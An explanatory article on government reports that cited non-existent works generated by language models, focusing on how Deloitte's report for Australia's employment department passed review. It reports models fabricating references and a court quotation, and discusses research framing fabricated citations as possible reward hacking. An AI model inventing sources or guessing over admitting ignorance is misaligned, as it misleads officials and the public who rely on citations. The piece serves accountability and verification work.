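# Official reports approved with fabricated AI-generated citations, and what their reviewers missed

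## What citations do in an official report, who checks them, and how a language model invents one

Since 2025, several public bodies have issued reports that cite studies, books, laws or passages from court rulings that do not exist. They include an Australian government department, the government of a Canadian province, South Africa's government, a White House commission and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Tech Policy Press' *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* lists three such documents from between May 2025 and April 2026. In most cases, the evidence suggests that someone had used a language model on the text or its references. A language model, such as the one behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a program that produces text by predicting likely next words. Several people handled each report before it was published, but they missed the false references.

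A citation in a government report lets readers check a claim against its source. If the report claims that a fifth of adolescents have symptoms of anxiety, readers cannot repeat the survey behind that number, but they can use the reference to find it, see who ran it and on how many people, and judge whether the claim follows. The Australian Government Style Manual's *Author–date* describes the usual format, in which the author's name and the date appear in the text and the full details appear in an alphabetical list at the end.

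Most readers never look up the sources a report cites. A minister or a journalist takes a reference as a sign that the report's author read the source. A false citation therefore lends a claim as much weight as a real one until somebody checks it.

### The review chain

Governments handle reports differently, but the guidance that several of them publish follows a common outline. The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), the British civil service's guide to quality in analysis, divides the work among four roles. A commissioner requests the analysis and accepts it at the end. An analyst does the work and tests it. An assurer, who must be independent of the analyst, reviews those tests and adds others where needed. An approver scrutinises the work of both and signs it off. A report meant for the public usually also goes through the drafter's superior, perhaps a lawyer, and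 a publishing team.

The drafter finds the sources and writes the sentences that rely on them, and may be the only person in the chain with a reason to open them. The drafter's superior, who may be a team leader or a partner in a consulting firm, reads to check that the argument is coherent and answers the question in the contract. Someone reading for that purpose has little reason to look at the reference list.

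When a department uses outside experts, they look mainly at method. The US Office of Management and Budget's rules for the peer review of government science, published in the Federal Register (2005), list what reviewers typically evaluate, from the clarity of the hypotheses through research design and data collection to whether the conclusions follow from the analysis. The list does not include references. An expert may still notice an odd one, but *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) suggests that this is rare. Scholars examining a model's answers to research questions caught invented citation details only by chance, one of them after seeing errors in their own name. Five experts found such details once they had a list of errors to look for.

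Commissioning officials compare the draft with what they asked for, and read it for tone and for anything that would embarrass the minister. Lawyers, if they see it, look for defamation or confidential material. When an outside firm has written the report, both groups are likely to assume that the firm has checked its sources. The Government Analysis Function holds the commissioning department accountable for outside work, but lets a contractor act as analyst, assurer and approver at once. In that case, the department receives the finished report with the contractor's word that somebody has checked it.

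The person who signs off a report sees the least of the raw material. Under the British guidance, the approver reviews "assurance evidence", which means evidence about the checks, and none of the four roles in the guidance includes the specific task of confirming that cited works exist. Ministers are even further from the raw material. According to the Victorian Public Sector Commission, in the Australian state of Victoria an officer may write the first draft of a brief and an executive may approve it before it reaches the minister. A minister who approves a report based on a brief has to trust everyone who handled the work earlier.

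Publishing teams handle presentation. GOV.WALES (2019) has its content designers review one another's drafts for spelling, tone, structure and style, and tells them that they "do not need to consider factual accuracy", which is checked separately later. In Britain, the Government Digital Service's *Fact checking content on GOV.UK* leaves fact checking to a subject expert, while the content team decides how to present the information. This guidance is for web pages, and a long report may get even less attention at this stage because it often arrives as a finished file.

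Guidance of this kind records what people are supposed to check. What they assume about one another mostly has to be inferred, because it is rarely written down. One exception is *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), a New York federal judge's ruling, which recounts the testimony of Peter LoDuca, a lawyer who signed a filing that his colleague Steven Schwartz had researched and written. LoDuca read it for "flow" and for large grammatical errors, but he opened none of the cases it cited because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than twenty-five years. Schwartz had taken cases from ChatGPT, and several of them did not exist.

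Some institutions do assign this job to a person. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, does it in two steps, described in *The Rigorous Process for Producing Fact-Based Information* (GAO, 2019). In "indexing", the team that wrote the report links every sentence to the evidence behind it. In "referencing", an analyst who took no part in the report opens each link and accepts or rejects the sentence. This line-by-line check comes after the supervisors and subject experts have finished with the draft (GAO, 2025). It would be hard to get a fabricated citation through, because the team would have no document to link to. But the procedure takes a lot of work, and under the British guidance, effort should be proportionate to risk, which looks low for a reference list.

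### Why the model produces a reference that does not exist

A language model without a search tool cannot look references up. It writes them as it writes any other sentence, one fragment at a time, choosing each fragment from the ones before it and from word patterns learned from a very large body of text. According to *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), this kind of training favours fluency and plausibility over accuracy. Plausible references are especially easy to produce because their form hardly varies: surname, initials, year, title, journal, volume, pages. But no rule connects an article with its page numbers, so a model cannot work them out and must have retained them from its training.

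Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave the problem a mathematical form. They imagined a test made up half of valid statements and half of plausible errors, and used the model's own probabilities to sort one from the other. They then proved a lower bound on how often the model generates errors:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

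Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous plausible statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, which is usually small after its initial training. For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the model is bad at telling valid statements from erroneous ones, and there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the minimum error rate is substantial. In one version of the bound, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The page range of a little-read article is a similar kind of fact. When the researchers asked three popular chatbots, none of them searching the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, they got three different titles and years, all wrong.

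A model could answer that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the later stages of training discourage this, because most of the tests developers use give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Under that scoring, a guess with even a small chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to openly available models and varied only the prompt. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in models that had been through the later training. It reduced fabrication in the three "base" models of the original design, which had not been through that training, but increased it in a fourth base model that Naboulsi added afterwards. It remains unclear whether rewards in training cause the difference, because a model that simply follows the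 instruction to supply citations would behave the same way.

### From an incomplete footnote to a complete false one

A language model can invent citations even when nobody asks it for new sources. Manuscripts often contain incomplete references, and completing them by hand means searching several registries for each entry, as *citecheck* (2026) points out. Asking a chatbot to complete or format the list seems like clerical help, and Deloitte used AI to format citations in its report for Australia's employment department.

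Take an invented case. An official drafting a paper on rural transport remembers a seminar talk and leaves this footnote:

> Marwick 2016, bus cuts and missed hospital appts

Marwick never published the talk. A colleague pastes the draft's footnotes into a chatbot and asks for full references in a uniform style. That style has places for initials, a title, a journal, a volume, an issue and pages, and the note supplies only a surname, a year and a topic. The model fills the rest with likely text. "J." is a common initial. The topic expands into the sort of title that health journals print, with a colon and a study design after it, and such a title makes some journals likelier than others. A journal that began in 2008 would have reached volume 9 by 2016. Articles of this type run to a dozen pages or so. The result:

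> Marwick, J. L. (2016). Bus service reductions and missed hospital appointments in rural areas: A retrospective cohort study. *Journal of Rural Transport and Health*, 9(2), 114–126.

Each part of the new entry fits the parts before it, but no person or software compared the entry with a catalogue. An editor would probably have queried the original note because it was visibly unfinished, whereas the new entry has no visible gaps to prompt a query. It also presents a talk as a cohort study, which makes the claim in the text look better supported than it was.

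Newer models can search the web, which helps, but they still fill gaps with invented details. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three such models the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for the complete bibliography entry. Only about half the entries were right in every field. The most common fault was a missing field, which a reader can at least see. But the models also made up values, most often page ranges, and sometimes described a different paper, getting the author, title and journal all wrong. Errors in page numbers and DOIs (the permanent identifiers that publishers assign to articles) were most common for recent papers. According to *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026), connecting a model to a database does not by itself prevent these errors, because the model may still corrupt the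 details while it processes the search results.

### Fabricated, altered and unsupported citations

A *fabricated citation* refers to a work, case or passage that does not exist. An *altered citation* refers to a real work but gives the wrong title, author, date, page or number. An *unsupported citation* refers to a real work that does not say what the report claims.

Fabricated references can be hard to distinguish from altered ones because models often start from a real publication. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), only 6% of the bad references were entirely invented, and most of the others distorted real publications. Naboulsi offers a workable test, which counts a wrong detail as an ordinary error if the reference still identifies the intended work and as a fabrication if it identifies a different one.

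A reader can't identify a fabricated citation by its appearance and has to search for the source. *CiteAudit* (2026), a test for citation-checking software, contains thousands of false references made by changing the titles, authors or other details of real ones while keeping the formatting valid. Tuquero (2025), in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report*, checked one article cited in the White House commission's report on children's health. A search for the title found no such article, the DOI led to an error page, and the journal issue named in the reference had a different article by different authors. This kind of check takes minutes and requires no expertise.

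Finding a different work where a citation points is stronger evidence of fabrication than finding nothing. Old government papers and book chapters are often missing from the indexes, so *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) has a separate class for "unresolved" references. The same uncertainty can also lead people to accept a fake. Schwartz searched for one of ChatGPT's cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and could not find it, but he told the court he had thought a missing case might be unpublished or hard to access. Castel found that the volume and page cited for it belonged to another case, and the clerk of the appeals court confirmed that *Varghese* was not genuine.

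To catch an altered citation, a checker has to find the cited work and compare every detail with the publisher's record, which is tedious. Even then, a wrong page number is weak evidence of AI use, because people made such mistakes long before chatbots existed.

Unsupported citations take the most work to detect. The link works and the title matches, so a checker who tests only whether the work exists will pass them. To catch one, someone has to get the source, read the relevant part and know enough to judge whether it supports the sentence. Three of the seven problem citations that Tuquero counted in the children's health report were of this kind.

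Officials had public warnings about invented material by the end of 2023. In June of that year, in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023), Judge Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers LoDuca and Schwartz and their firm. By early November, a group of Australian academics had apologised for a submission to a parliamentary inquiry into consultancies. ACS's *Australian academics caught in generative AI scandal* reports that they had relied on Google's chatbot Bard. Bard's false claims included one that Deloitte had advised a bank on a scheme to defraud its customers, according to *Senate publishes false KPMG and Deloitte claims invented by AI* (2023). Press reports placed the submission before the Senate, but iTnews' *Parliament published a submission containing AI-drafted 'inaccuracies'* reports that Senator Richard Colbeck, apparently speaking of the same case, said it had gone to a joint committee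 and that the secretariats' capacity to check such things was "clearly limited".

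## Released correspondence: how Deloitte's report for Australia's employment department was approved

The Australian case is the best documented, because two government departments released their correspondence with the consulting firm Deloitte, which wrote the report. Under Australia's freedom-of-information law, people can request internal government records, and agencies often remove names before releasing them. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which commissioned the report, released emails from the last week of drafting and the briefs its officials prepared for the minister. The Department of Finance, whose panel of approved consultants DEWR had used, released Deloitte's own account of its use of AI. The correspondence covers some days almost hour by hour but contains little about what happened inside Deloitte.

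### What the department bought

The report was about the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system that penalises people on unemployment payments who miss appointments or do not look for enough jobs. Penalties range from suspending a payment to cancelling it, and software applied many of them. In July 2024 Natalie James, DEWR's secretary (its most senior official), paused one type of cancellation after government lawyers questioned whether the decisions were valid. James later paused others.

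In December 2024, DEWR hired Deloitte to examine whether the software worked as intended and matched the legislation and policy behind it. The price was A$439,142, according to the briefing papers in DEWR's *Commonwealth Ombudsman Investigation into the Targeted Compliance Framework Draft report 1* (2025). The engagement began on 23 December, and that afternoon an assistant director sent Deloitte an email, later released by DEWR (2024), with reading material that included what appears from its file name to be a spreadsheet of the system's known bugs.

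Deloitte held 25 interviews, read more than 150 documents, and assessed 370 of the system's rules and over 10,000 lines of code. It delivered a Statement of Assurance on 18 June 2025 and a Final Report on 4 July. Deloitte concluded that it could not give an assurance that the system worked reliably or fully in line with law and policy. The Final Report added 46 recommendations.

The assignment excluded legal analysis of the social security legislation, but the Final Report cited statutes, court rulings and legal scholarship. Most of the false citations that later made the news were in this legal material. Officials reading for the technical findings may have treated it as background, though this is a guess.

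The Final Report was originally due on 23 May, but two contract variations in June moved the date to 20 June and then to 30 June. They also extended the contract to 4 July, and Deloitte delivered the report on that last day. In its released letters, Deloitte did not blame the deadline for what followed.

### The approved use of AI, and two that nobody had approved

On 2 September 2025, Deloitte wrote to Anush Avakian, a senior official at the Department of Finance, to describe its use of AI. The Department of Finance (2025) later released the letter. According to the letter, Deloitte and DEWR discussed during the review where generative AI might help. Deloitte wrote a proposal that covered the tools, the process, the risks and ways to reduce them. DEWR assessed the proposal and agreed that Deloitte could analyse computer code with a ChatGPT-based set of tools, which DEWR licensed and hosted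 in its own cloud account.

Shortly before delivering the report, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and the firm's in-house chatbot, MyAssist, for what the firm called "publishing related tasks". MyAssist runs on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

One task was to shorten the team's summary of a court case in which Deanna Amato sued the Commonwealth over robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients. For the other task, someone entered the full source list and the draft citations, and asked the tool to complete and format the citations according to a style guide. A request like this can lead the tool to fill gaps in a footnote with false details.

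Tania Rishniw, the DEWR deputy secretary responsible for the contract, wrote to Deloitte on 8 September that the department had agreed to AI tools for analysing code. In the letter, which DEWR (2025) released, she also noted that Deloitte had acknowledged not following its own policy on telling clients about AI. Nothing in the released records suggests that DEWR knew about the citation work or the case summary before publication.

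Neither department has released the prompts, the text that went into the tools or the text that came out, so it is unclear how the errors arose. If the source list was complete and all its entries were real, the model must have replaced or distorted some of them while formatting the citations. But the list may already have contained works that did not exist, perhaps from earlier use of a chatbot. The published passage on Amato also contained a quotation that the judge never wrote. The model may have added it while shortening the summary, or it may already have been there.

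Deloitte told Finance that it had trained everyone on the team to review AI output against source materials. It said its staff had reviewed the output, and that "while this review corrected some errors, not all were identified". It did not say who did the review, how many errors they corrected or what kind. The kind matters because a reviewer who finds one invented work in a machine-completed list has good reason to look up all the others. If the corrected errors were only misplaced commas and italics, the reviewer had no such warning. Deloitte also mentioned reviews of MyAssist's output and of the code-analysis tools, but not of what ChatGPT had produced for the publishing tasks, although that may just be loose drafting.

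### The email of 1 July

At 12:01 pm on Tuesday 1 July 2025, an assistant director in DEWR's Strategic Program Office emailed Deloitte a plan for the rest of the week. DEWR would send any feedback or edits by close of business on Wednesday. Deloitte would address them and remove the "DRAFT" watermark on Thursday, then deliver the report on Friday. Deloitte replied within the hour to confirm that the final report would be dated 4 July. DEWR (2025) released both emails with the names removed.

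Under the plan, DEWR had about a day and a half to comment on a report with 141 numbered footnotes, some citing several works. At five minutes a footnote, one person would have needed almost twelve hours to look them all up, and could just have finished by doing nothing else. Officials may have seen earlier versions, since the contract provided for a presentation of a draft. But the plan did not include a check of the sources or a request for Deloitte to confirm that it had done one.

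The email listed twelve "initial formatting issues". Three were links that led to a "page not found" error. Six were stray spaces in web addresses, and two of those entries each covered a pair of footnotes. The last three concerned page numbers, such as one missing from page 134. In all, the official found faulty links in eleven footnotes, ranging from number 1 to number 138. Someone must have clicked on links in the footnotes to find these errors, but no released record describes DEWR checking the references more closely before publication.

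Clicking on a link shows only whether the address works. If the page does not open, the author may have mistyped the address, the publisher may have moved the page, or a language model may have made the address up. The books and journal articles that later turned out not to exist were cited without links, so this check could not catch them.

A second document from the same release helps show what the check caught. After the press raised the errors, DEWR officials compiled a table of the report's references and marked each one "Accurate" or "Review required". The faults in the July email match the footnotes in that table. For example, the official had found one link shared by footnotes 41 and 47 and another shared by 134 and 138, and in the table the footnotes in each pair cite the same document. The July draft therefore very probably had the same footnotes in the same order as the published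 report.

If so, all eleven footnotes with faulty links cited real documents, because officials later marked each linked source "Accurate". The July check had therefore found no fabricated citations. The official listed footnote 47 because of a space in its link, but not footnote 48, which cited a book that does not exist. Footnote 101 cited the same book, just before two more footnotes that the official had flagged.

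Two other footnotes in the published report had stray text in their web addresses. The address in footnote 121 ran on into "digital.gov.au+10digital.gov", and the one in footnote 133 ended with several repeats of "dewr.gov.au+2". These strings look like the labels ChatGPT attaches to sources it finds on the web, which can end up in a document when someone copies its answer. The table's compilers, working after the scandal had broken, recorded footnote 121 as a broken link and an outdated version of the document, and marked footnote 133 "Accurate". Nobody mentions the strings in the released emails.

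Deloitte and DEWR both treated the references as a matter of presentation. Deloitte described completing the citations as a publishing task, and the DEWR official described faults in them as formatting issues. Both descriptions make the work look like something to tidy up in the last days before delivery, after the subject experts have finished with the text.

### Six weeks between delivery and publication

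DEWR received the Final Report on 4 July and published it on 14 August, though press accounts often give the month of publication as July, the date on the report. Officials wrote in a briefing note for a Senate hearing that the department had used the time to consider the recommendations and analysis carefully. DEWR had the report for nearly six weeks before publication, so the tight schedule of early July cannot fully explain why nobody there noticed the false citations. The released papers do not mention a check of the references in that period.

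The papers include the briefs for Amanda Rishworth, the minister for employment and workplace relations. A deputy secretary signed the brief on the Statement of Assurance on 4 July. A first assistant secretary, one rank lower, cleared the brief on the Final Report on 13 August, the day before publication. DEWR removed that official's name. In both briefs, DEWR asked Rishworth to "note" the document, meaning to acknowledge receiving the information, and did not ask for her approval. The released copy of the August brief has no date next to Rishworth's name, so it is unclear whether she saw the brief before the report went online.

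According to the August brief, various teams had been "consulted as part of the Assurance Review", including the department's lawyers, internal auditors and IT staff. That could mean Deloitte had interviewed them, and it does not establish that any of them read the finished report. The brief used the future tense for the lawyers, who "will consider the Final Report" to inform later briefings. They were probably best placed to notice a false quotation from a famous welfare case. The brief's section on risks covered the cost of the recommendations, the long timetable and the burden on other agencies, but not the quality of the report's evidence.

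Officials were also under pressure to publish. On 30 July the Senate ordered the government to produce the two Deloitte documents. That day DEWR gave welfare advocacy groups an embargoed copy of the Statement of Assurance and of the Final Report's recommendations. On 6 August the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a critical report on the same penalty system. Talking points drafted for Rishworth included a line that the minister had asked the department to release the reports as soon as possible.

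At some point DEWR also paid Deloitte's final instalment, which, according to Rishniw's September letter, depended on a Final Report that met professional quality standards. Somebody in the department must therefore have accepted the report as good enough to pay for, and this was probably the client's most consequential sign-off. The released documents do not show who accepted it or when.

### The newspaper's questions

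The Australian Financial Review and Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, brought the errors to light. On Friday 22 August, eight days after publication, one of the newspaper's journalists wrote to DEWR about a "welfare academic", presumably Rudge, who had found a significant number of errors. The journalist named two books attributed to the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford, who had confirmed that neither existed, and an article attributed to Carolyn Adams that did not seem to exist either. The journalist also named an article by Terry Carney that the report had cited under a wrong title, and added that Carney's argument went against the recommendation Deloitte had used it to support.

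Rishniw forwarded it to Deloitte at 1:41 p.m. and asked for a response and an assurance by the end of the day. At 4:24 p.m. Deloitte sent DEWR its planned statement to the newspaper for approval. In it, the firm stood by its work and said that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". Fifteen minutes later a DEWR official declined to approve the statement because it rested on Deloitte's own assurance processes. The official still thanked the firm for its "confirmation of accuracy in the content of the report", although Deloitte had so far asserted this without providing evidence.

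Deloitte's formal letter, which did not mention AI, arrived at 8:35 that evening. The firm claimed that the errors were "limited to the footnotes and Reference list only" and did not affect the substance. It apologised for "any inconvenience caused" and attached replacements for eleven footnotes. Seven of these replaced a non-existent book by Crawford with a different work that Crawford had co-written or co-edited, so the errors seem to go beyond titles that did not fully match. On Carney, the firm argued that the supposed conflict was "largely academic in nature" and misguided.

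Shortly before noon on Wednesday 27 August, DEWR's deputy secretary thanked Deloitte for its quick response but warned that the continuing questions were affecting confidence in the report. By 3:07 p.m. the same journalist had sent the department a second query, about a quotation that the report attributed to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a judgment by "Justice Davis" in the Amato case. The judge's name was Davies, and the court's orders contained neither those paragraphs nor the quoted words. The case number in the report belonged to an unrelated migration case.

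This second query undermined the letter of 22 August, because the quotation was a passage attributed to a court, not just a faulty reference. Deloitte later confirmed that the summary of the case on page 58 had contained errors. The deputy secretary asked for a full check of "all references, citations and other statements", and for the recipient at Deloitte to give a personal assurance that the firm would verify the report before sending it back. DEWR was again asking Deloitte to vouch for its own work, but this time officials also did some checking themselves. Their table of references includes Deloitte's replacements from 22 August, so they must have finished it after that date.

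DEWR did not ask Deloitte about AI in any of its emails from those two days, although the newspaper had already published a story on 22 August headlined "Academics raise alarm over suspected AI use in Deloitte report". Officials may have asked by telephone or at a meeting, but the releases include no notes of such conversations.

### Who told whom about AI

Deloitte gave its fuller account to Finance, which had to consider whether the matter counted as a "Significant Event" under the panel agreement. In the letter of 2 September, Deloitte wrote that an investigation prompted by the newspaper's query had confirmed that AI had caused errors in the citations. It had also reviewed both documents again and found "further inaccurate outputs". A second dispute arose from Deloitte's statement that "DEWR was advised of the nature and cause of the errors", as well as of the press query and the planned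 response.

Rishniw contradicted this in the letter of 8 September, which DEWR sent the next morning. Rishniw wrote that Deloitte staff had apologised at once and described the problem as "poorly transcribed citations and references", but had "at no point" told the department that generative AI was the cause. Rishniw asked Deloitte to correct the statement in writing and copy DEWR into its future letters to Finance about the contract.

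The earlier documents support Rishniw's version. Deloitte's draft press statement and its letter of 22 August both blamed the errors on referencing and did not mention AI. Deloitte conceded the point on 12 September, when it wrote to Finance that DEWR had not been told of the AI cause, "as we had previously understood to be the case", according to HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*. By this account, someone at the firm had wrongly believed that a colleague had informed the client. The released letters do not show who that was, or whether the belief was reasonable.

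Finance may have heard about the AI use before DEWR did. Deloitte discussed the press coverage with Avakian on 25 August, and the email accompanying the letter of 2 September described the circumstances as "consistent with" that discussion. If the discussion covered the AI tools, the panel's manager knew about them two days before DEWR's deputy secretary wrote to Deloitte, still referring to "incorrect citations". The email is too brief to show whether it did.

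### The refund and the replacement report

In the same letter of 8 September, Rishniw asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11 immediately, citing the quality of the report and the firm's admitted failure to follow its policy on disclosing AI use. Deloitte agreed. The repayment was about 22% of the contract price and reduced the department's net cost to A$341,554.89. DEWR kept the report and stood by its findings, so a partial refund made some sense from its point of view.

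Deloitte delivered new versions of the Final Report and the Statement of Assurance on 26 September. Its chief risk officer had directed what the firm called an "Independent Review" of both documents. The reviewers answered to Deloitte, though they may have been independent of the original team. Deloitte listed corrected footnotes and references, a revised Amato summary, edits to grammar and structure, and an addition to the methodology. It also confirmed that the findings and recommendations had not changed. Rishniw had asked for a statement that DEWR could publish with the new report, explaining how the firm had verified the citations. In its letter, Deloitte named the officer in charge but did not describe the method.

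The addition to the methodology disclosed the use of GPT-4o on DEWR's own systems for code analysis, which the department had approved. According to Deloitte's description of the change, it did not cover the two uses of AI that Deloitte had linked to the errors, which were formatting citations and shortening the case summary.

The omission affected how outsiders understood the case. Tadros and Karp (2025) reported in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* that Rudge took the new passage as "a confession, albeit buried in the methodology section". Rudge concluded that an AI had done the core analysis and that nobody could trust the recommendations. The letters, most of which became public only later, do not support so strong a conclusion. The client had agreed to the use of AI on the code, and Deloitte traced the false citations to separate tasks at the end. But Rudge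 was right that the first version had not disclosed any AI use, and the letters do not rule out errors from the code analysis. When Deloitte admitted to Finance that its review had missed some errors, it referred to both the code-analysis tools and MyAssist without specifying which had produced them.

An unnamed source also told Tadros and Karp that an internal Deloitte review had linked the problems to human error and had reached no conclusion about the incorrect use of AI tools. This is hard to reconcile with the letter of 2 September, in which Deloitte had already confirmed that AI tools caused errors. The source may have meant a different review, or the firm may have regarded the staff's failure to check the output as the real error.

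DEWR put the new versions on its website on Friday 3 October, before a long weekend in much of the country. Its download page, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025), describes the update as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". This understates the changes. Tadros and Karp found more than a dozen deletions of non-existent references and footnotes, along with a rewritten reference list, and Deloitte's own letter included the revised court summary in the body of the report. According to HCAMag, the department confirmed that people had checked the new version's citations without AI.

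### The apology and the Senate hearings

Senators questioned officials about the report in October and December at estimates hearings, where Senate committees examine government spending. On the evening of 8 October, Finance officials admitted that they had learned of the errors from media reports and called Deloitte's behaviour "troubling", according to the Greens' press release *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). The party was attacking both the firm and the government, so it may have quoted selectively. But the claim about the media fits the correspondence, in which the earliest contact between Finance and Deloitte about the errors came three days after the first newspaper story.

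James appeared before the Senate Education and Employment Legislation Committee the next day. The daily summary in the committee's *Supplementary Budget Estimates 2025–26* (2025) shows that senators discussed the commissioning of Deloitte and the use of AI in the report. According to The Greens, James and the minister at the hearing, Murray Watt, both thought Deloitte should apologise.

Five days later Deloitte's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, did so in *Apology* (2025), a letter to James dated 14 October. In the firm's plainest admission, she accepted responsibility and conceded that Deloitte had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes" in this case.

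This is hard to reconcile with what Deloitte had told Finance six weeks earlier. In September the firm said that staff had reviewed the AI output in accordance with their training and the firm's policies, but had missed some errors. Gorton's letter implies that the firm did not follow its own procedure properly. The accounts could both be true if someone glanced over the output but no one did the fuller check that Deloitte's rules required, such as a comparison with the sources or a review by a partner. Gorton did not name the processes. Gorton's account deserves more weight because it is later, comes from the head of the firm and goes against the firm's interest. The difference matters because a properly conducted review that still missed the errors would suggest that the procedure was weak, rather than that the firm had failed to enforce it.

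At the hearing on 3 December, James corrected the October evidence. Deloitte had in fact apologised on 22 August, but only for the "inconvenience" (*Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report*, 2025). Rishniw's letter of 8 September had also mentioned an immediate apology, so the department already had this information on file when James first gave evidence. James believed Deloitte had since disciplined staff for failing to vet AI output, but did not know how many. Officials told the senators they could seek further repayments, depending on the outcome of an inquiry by Finance.

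Neither the committee's summaries nor the press accounts of the hearings identify the official who accepted the Final Report or describe any check of its sources by DEWR before publication. The list of twelve formatting issues is still the only such check on record. The list's author is known only by rank and office, and the email does not show whether a superior had asked for the list or read it. Readers can identify Rishniw as the deputy secretary who handled the dispute because DEWR redacted the name from one release but left it in another. They cannot identify the first assistant secretary who cleared the August brief.

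Less is known about Deloitte's side. The departments removed the names of the partners who signed the August and September letters. According to an unnamed source in *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report*, the partner responsible for the report was "retiring" from the firm by December, but the newspaper did not name the partner. The public record does not show who entered the citations into the chatbot, who reviewed the result, or whether the responsible partner knew about either before the report went to the client.

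## A line-by-line check: what was wrong with the Australian report's references

The reference table that DEWR released with its emails covers both of Deloitte's documents, the Statement of Assurance and the Final Report. Officials marked references "Accurate" or "Review required", usually with a short note or a link to the source. The table records far more errors than the handful reported in the press, although officials missed some and flagged some references that were correct.

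### Who compiled the table, and when

The table is undated, and the release does not name the officials who compiled it. They finished it after Deloitte sent its replacement references on the evening of Friday 22 August 2025, but had probably written most of it by the following Wednesday afternoon, when DEWR passed on the newspaper's second query. In that query, the newspaper explained that Deloitte had given the *Amato* case the number of a different case. The official who checked *Amato* noted only "unable to find report although this case exists", which suggests that the query had not yet arrived.

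Several people may have shared the work. The table has two halves, one for each document, with different column headings and verdicts that sometimes conflict. For example, the same 2025 amending Act is marked "Accurate" in one half and "Review required" in the other. An official wrote "I am not 100% sure" about the year of another reference. Karp (2025), in *Deloitte's AI-tainted Employment Department Report Was Worse Than First Thought*, described the exercise as a "quick review" that the department began reluctantly after the first news story.

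### What the 59 flags mean

The table has 185 entries, 45 for the Statement of Assurance and 140 for the Final Report. Officials marked 59 of them (almost a third) "Review required", 13 in the Statement and 46 in the Final Report. In early November 2025 Karp reported the same number of "potential errors", so the figure almost certainly comes from this table.

It is not a count of false sources. One entry may cover several consecutive footnotes, and a source that Deloitte cited repeatedly has several entries, so the 59 flags concern only about 35 different sources. DEWR did not sort the flags by type, but the officials' notes and the press reports allow a rough sorting:

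| Fault | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated work | 10 | Two books attributed to Crawford; articles attributed to Adams and Regnell |
| Work that officials could not find | 16 | A 2003 article attributed to Peter Whiteford; a 2014 speech by "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry" |
| Real case, fabricated passage | 1 | *Amato* |
| Altered citation | 18 | Carney's article under a false title; an Ombudsman's report with the wrong number |
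| Ordinary slip or no clear error | 14 | A link to the wrong page; a policy that has since changed |

The ten fabricated entries cite four works. The newspaper raised three of them, the books and the article, in August. The fourth is a paper on software planning attributed to Björn Regnell, a Swedish professor, which Tadros and Karp also described as non-existent.

Many of the works that officials could not find are probably fabricated too, but failing to find them in a quick review does not prove it. Deloitte marked one, a policy brief from a welfare organisation, "copy on file with author", so it may never have been online. Another was a 2018 overview of the penalty system attributed to a predecessor of DEWR. The 2014 speech looks more suspicious. An official noted that there is a Justice Perry and a Dr Natalie Cujes, and that the forum where the speech was supposedly given met in July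 and November that year but not in September. A language model is more likely than a typing error to have merged two people into one judge.

Most of the altered citations have small faults. Deloitte gave the Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2017 robodebt report the number 3 instead of 2, and swapped the first names of two accounting scholars, Miklos Vasarhelyi and Michael Alles. In both documents it also cited sections 42UC to 42UO of the social security legislation, which do not exist. It correctly cited section 42AF elsewhere, so it may have meant a real range and got one letter wrong. The mistake is still awkward, because Deloitte criticised DEWR in the same report for being unable to trace its rules back to the legislation.

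In the last group, officials often flagged references for reasons that had little to do with accuracy. Four of the 14 flags concern a risk management policy that Deloitte dated to 2014, though the government had updated it in 2022. In another case, the official could not open the paper.

Officials recorded whether each source existed and whether its details were right. The table has no column for whether the source supported Deloitte's claim, and officials did not flag any reference as unsupported.

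Officials also passed some altered citations. Deloitte listed Terry Carney's article "The New Digital Future for Welfare" under the *Monash University Law Review* in the Statement and under the *UNSW Law Journal Forum* in the Final Report. Officials marked both versions "Accurate", although at least one must be wrong unless Carney published the article twice. They also accepted a study of Dutch social assistance both as a book chapter and as a journal article. They flagged the wrong number on the Ombudsman's report three times and missed it twice. The true number of altered citations is therefore higher than 18.

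### A book that nobody wrote, cited by page

The best-known error is a citation of *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State*, supposedly Lisa Burton Crawford's study of Centrelink, the agency that pays welfare benefits. Deloitte listed it as published by Federation Press in 2021. Crawford, a law professor at the University of Sydney, did not write it, though she had written blog posts with similar titles and a 2017 book called *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution*. A language model trained on text that paired her name with such phrases could easily have produced the title.

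The Final Report cited the book in six footnotes, at pages 45–46, 45–47, 47–49, 112–114, 112–115 and 122–125. A reader would assume that someone at Deloitte had read the book and returned to certain passages. The Statement also cited it once, without page numbers.

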